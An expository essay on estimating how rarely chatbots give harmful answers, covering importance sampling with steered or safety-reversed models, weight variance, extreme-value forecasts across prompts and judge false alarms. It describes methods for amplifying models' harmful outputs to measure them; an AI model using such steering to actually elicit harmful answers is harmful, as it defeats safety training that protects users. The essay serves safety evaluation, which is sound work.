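With even steering, 1,000 answers include about 250 harmful ones. Each has a weight of 0.0004, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0004/1,000, or 0.01%, which matches the true rate. The standard error is 5.5% of that rate. Plain sampling would need about 3.3 million answers to be as precise.

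With uneven steering, about 90% of samples of 1,000 contain no hedged harmful answer, which gives an estimate of 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate. Most of the other samples contain exactly one, which raises the estimate to 0.082%, about eight times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but almost none of them is close to the true rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts that explain this. If r is the share of the steered model's answers that the judge flags, and D is the variance of the flagged answers' weights divided by the square of their mean, then

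(standard error / true rate)² = (1 − r + D) / (r × k)

Stronger steering helps by raising r, but it can also raise D. In the example, D is zero with even steering and about 1,600 with uneven steering. If uneven steering produced hedged harmful answers only once in a million tries, the standard error would be 25 times the true rate, which is eight times the standard error from plain sampling.

A researcher may not notice the problem, because a sample with no hedged harmful answers contains about 250 blunt ones with identical weights, which makes the estimate look very precise. Yang and colleagues warn that researchers can't use the observed weights to detect kinds of harm that the sample missed.

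Long answers make large weights more likely, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the real chatbot is 5% more likely than the steered model to choose each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 17,000. Angell and colleagues limit the weights by mixing the steered model's token probabilities with the real chatbot's, and by switching to the real chatbot after a certain number of tokens, after which all the ratios are 1. If the real chatbot makes up half of the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 2, so with a switch after ten tokens no weight can exceed 1,024.

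They chose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point by running a trial on a tenth of the prompts. The trial gave higher scores to settings that made the answers flagged by the judge more probable, weighting each answer by how likely the real chatbot is to write it. They then used the same settings for all the prompts.

### Five chatbots and 313 prompts

The main test gave StrongREJECT's 313 harmful prompts, without any attack, to five chatbots: two Llama models (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. The version of StrongREJECT trained for judging scored each answer, and a score of at least 0.75 out of 1 counted as harmful.

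For comparison, Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers to every prompt by plain sampling. When each chatbot gave only its most likely answer, the judge flagged Llama 3.1's answer (the 8-billion-parameter version) on 1.6% of prompts and Olmo's on 0.3%. With 10,000 answers per prompt, the judge flagged at least one answer on 74.0% of prompts for Llama 3.1 and 17.9% for Olmo.

Estimates from 1,000 steered answers mostly agreed with those from the 10,000 plain ones. Angell and colleagues report that steering needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 steered answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the chatbot's weights.

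The evidence is weakest for the rarest harms. A plain estimate of 1 in 10,000 comes from a single flagged answer, so its exact 95% interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The comparison also leaves out prompts with no flags in 10,000 answers. A prompt with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its plain estimate is at least ten times too high. The published estimates go as low as 5 in a trillion, which is far too low for 10,000 answers to confirm.

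### Tests by other researchers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested the method on Llama 3.1 with a budget of 1,024 samples. Its average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm, with the largest error for illegal goods, where the rate under plain sampling was 0.25%. Their own method was off by 14% to 26%. It draws every token from the real chatbot, but pauses at intervals to copy the partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful and drop some of the others, adjusting the answers' statistical weights to compensate. Each method was run only five times, and the rates were far higher than the lowest that Angell and colleagues report.

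Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied security flaws in code, which a program can check for. They sampled from a more harmful model that reversed the effect of safety training on the token probabilities. Importance sampling was typically off by a factor of 1.2 for short expressions, where a flaw takes only one form. For whole functions, where a flaw can take several forms, one estimate was more than 60 times too low, and another was 11 times too high because of a single heavily weighted sample.

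Reichherzer and colleagues propose a different estimate from the same samples. They use the token probabilities to calculate how fast the failure rate falls as they reduce the amplification, then extend that trend to the real model. This assumes the logarithm of the rate falls linearly. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct count, though one was about eight times too low.

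### From 900 prompts to 90,000

An accurate estimate for one prompt doesn't show how a chatbot will respond to other prompts, even very similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another chatbot rewrite each StrongREJECT prompt 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Llama 3.1's estimated probability of harm was about 1 in 8 million for one prompt about spreading xenophobia and 28% for that prompt's most harmful rewrite.

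A developer therefore wants to know the highest probability that any prompt will reach once millions of people use the chatbot. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate it from a small test. They convert each prompt's probability of harm, p, into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For the highest scores, they assume that

log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

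They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share 1/n of prompts exceeds, which is

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

In other words, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same factor. Suppose that, in a test of 900 prompts, the tenth-highest probability is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. The tenth-highest of 900 corresponds to the highest of 90, so going from 90 prompts to 900 reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. A line through these two points gives:

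| Prompts | Exponent | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 900 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 9,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 90,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, in which the maximum of many independent draws tends to follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume it follows the Gumbel distribution. They justify this by a loose analogy with how language models improve during training, so the case for the method depends mainly on how well it predicts.

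To test it, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They measured the probabilities with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

Over all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2,500. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than too high. The test and deployment prompts came from the same source, so the experiment doesn't cover attackers who change their approach.

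### A fixed text in place of harm

In the main experiments, p was the probability of one exact sentence, such as a particular one-line answer on how to make chlorine gas. Jones and colleagues chose this to save computation. A chatbot can calculate the probability of a given text in a single pass, whereas drawing 10,000 answers to each of 100,000 prompts would take a billion answers per topic. Calculating the probability directly also gives exact values for tiny probabilities and needs no judge.

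However, the same instructions in different words don't count, so the probability of the sentence can be far below the probability of harm. The 86% therefore measures how well the extrapolation works for fixed sentences, not how well anyone can forecast harmful answers in general.

Jones and colleagues partly addressed this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a keyword, such as an ingredient. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for assuming that the highest probability in the test would not rise. With so few answers per prompt, they could measure only fairly common behaviour. Keyword matching is also a crude test, because a refusal that warns against mixing two chemicals may name both.

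Angell and colleagues present importance sampling as a way to avoid needing a fixed text, since it estimates the probability of any answer the judge flags. They split 7,725 rewritten prompts at random, used 30% to predict the highest probabilities among the rest, and report that the predictions were reliable. This is a much easier test than going from 900 prompts to 90,000, because their second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and rewrites of the same original prompt could appear in both.

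They also didn't extrapolate. They predicted the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds a probability of harm t as 1 − F^n, where F is the share of test prompts at or below t. When no test prompt exceeds t, F is 1 and the prediction is zero for any n. Forecasting harm beyond the range of the test would require combining both methods, using importance sampling to estimate the ten highest probabilities for the line.

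Combining them is risky because the ten highest of 900 noisy estimates will include many that are too high by chance. A single heavily weighted answer can put a prompt in the top ten, so a developer should draw fresh samples for the top prompts before fitting the line. Angell and colleagues did a similar check by drawing 100 plain answers to each of 100 prompts and to its most harmful rewrite. With Llama 3.1, the judge flagged at least one answer for 11% of the original prompts and 61% of the rewrites, so the high estimates were not just noise in the weights, although the same judge scored both.

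### The judge's errors set a floor

Importance sampling estimates how often the judge flags the real chatbot's answers, so the estimate includes the judge's errors. Suppose 1 in 100,000 answers is harmful, and the judge flags all of those but also 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. Among 10 million answers drawn by plain sampling, it flags 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so 99% of the flags are false. The measured rate is about 0.1%, roughly 100 times the true rate. More samples or better steering would only bring the estimate closer to that wrong figure. The misclassification formula is even less practical here than at a harm rate of 0.2%, because knowing the false-alarm rate to within half of the true harm rate would take about 40 million human-labelled harmless answers.

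The results with Olmo suggest that StrongREJECT's judge does much better than this on ordinary refusals. If every flag on Olmo's answers were false, and the false-alarm rate were the same for all prompts, a rate of about 1 in 50,000 would be enough to flag at least one answer for 17.9% of prompts. But even that rate would make two-thirds of the flags false when 1 in 100,000 answers is harmful. For Llama 3.1, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 7,400 would be enough to produce the 74.0%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can be wrong, but they report no human check of its verdicts. The agreement between steered and plain estimates doesn't check the verdicts either, because both used the same judge.

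Extrapolation can amplify the judge's errors because it uses only the highest probabilities. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a tenth of the harmless answers to 1% of prompts, perhaps because those prompts ask for fiction. In a test of 900 prompts, about nine would have a measured probability of 10% from false alarms alone. These would make up nearly all of the ten points on the line, so the forecast would reflect the judge's mistakes instead of the chatbot's harm. Using a fixed target sentence avoids these false alarms but misses every other harmful answer.

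### Steered answers and the judge's accuracy

A judge that always gives the same text the same verdict does so whichever model wrote it, so with enough samples, steering adds no bias of its own. But steering changes the mix of texts, and with it the judge's accuracy. A steered chatbot may write blunt instructions that the judge easily recognizes, while the real chatbot's rare harmful answers are hedged and harder to judge. Strong steering can also produce rambling text unlike the judge's training data. A sensitivity measured on steered answers could therefore be too high or too low for the real chatbot, unless the researcher weights the answers when calculating it.

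The choice of steering settings also depends on the judge. The trial selects settings that produce answers the judge flags, so the steered model may rarely write harm that the judge overlooks. Liu and colleagues tested something similar with a small story-writing model and a toxicity classifier. They set up each method for one definition of toxic, then lowered the cutoff so that more stories counted, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples with Angell and colleagues' method, the estimate was 58% too low. With their own method, the errors were between 1% and 14%.

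### Labelling the answers with the largest weights

In the example with even steering, a harmless answer has a weight of 1.33 and a harmful one has a weight of 0.0004. One false alarm therefore adds as much to the estimate as about 3,300 harmful answers. If the judge flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, a sample of 1,000 has a 53% chance of containing at least one false alarm. One false alarm raises the estimate from 0.01% to 0.14%.

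This also makes the error easy to fix. The sample has about 251 flagged answers, and the false alarm carries 93% of their total weight. A person who reads the flagged answers from highest weight to lowest will find it first, and replacing the judge's label with the human one brings the estimate back to 0.01%. With plain sampling, a person would have to read about 11 flagged answers to find each harmful one, and collecting 250 harmful answers would take 2.5 million samples.

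If people confirm that a heavily weighted answer is harmful, this suggests that the real chatbot tends to write a kind of harmful answer that the steered one rarely writes, like the hedged answers in the uneven case. The researcher should then adjust the steering and draw a new sample, because the old one may have missed most of that harm.

As in the stratified audit, people should also label some of the answers that the judge passed, treating plain refusals as a separate group. Among the rest, they should start with the answers that have the largest weights. A hedged answer with a weight of 0.8 that the judge wrongly passed would affect the estimate more than all the blunt answers it caught combined.
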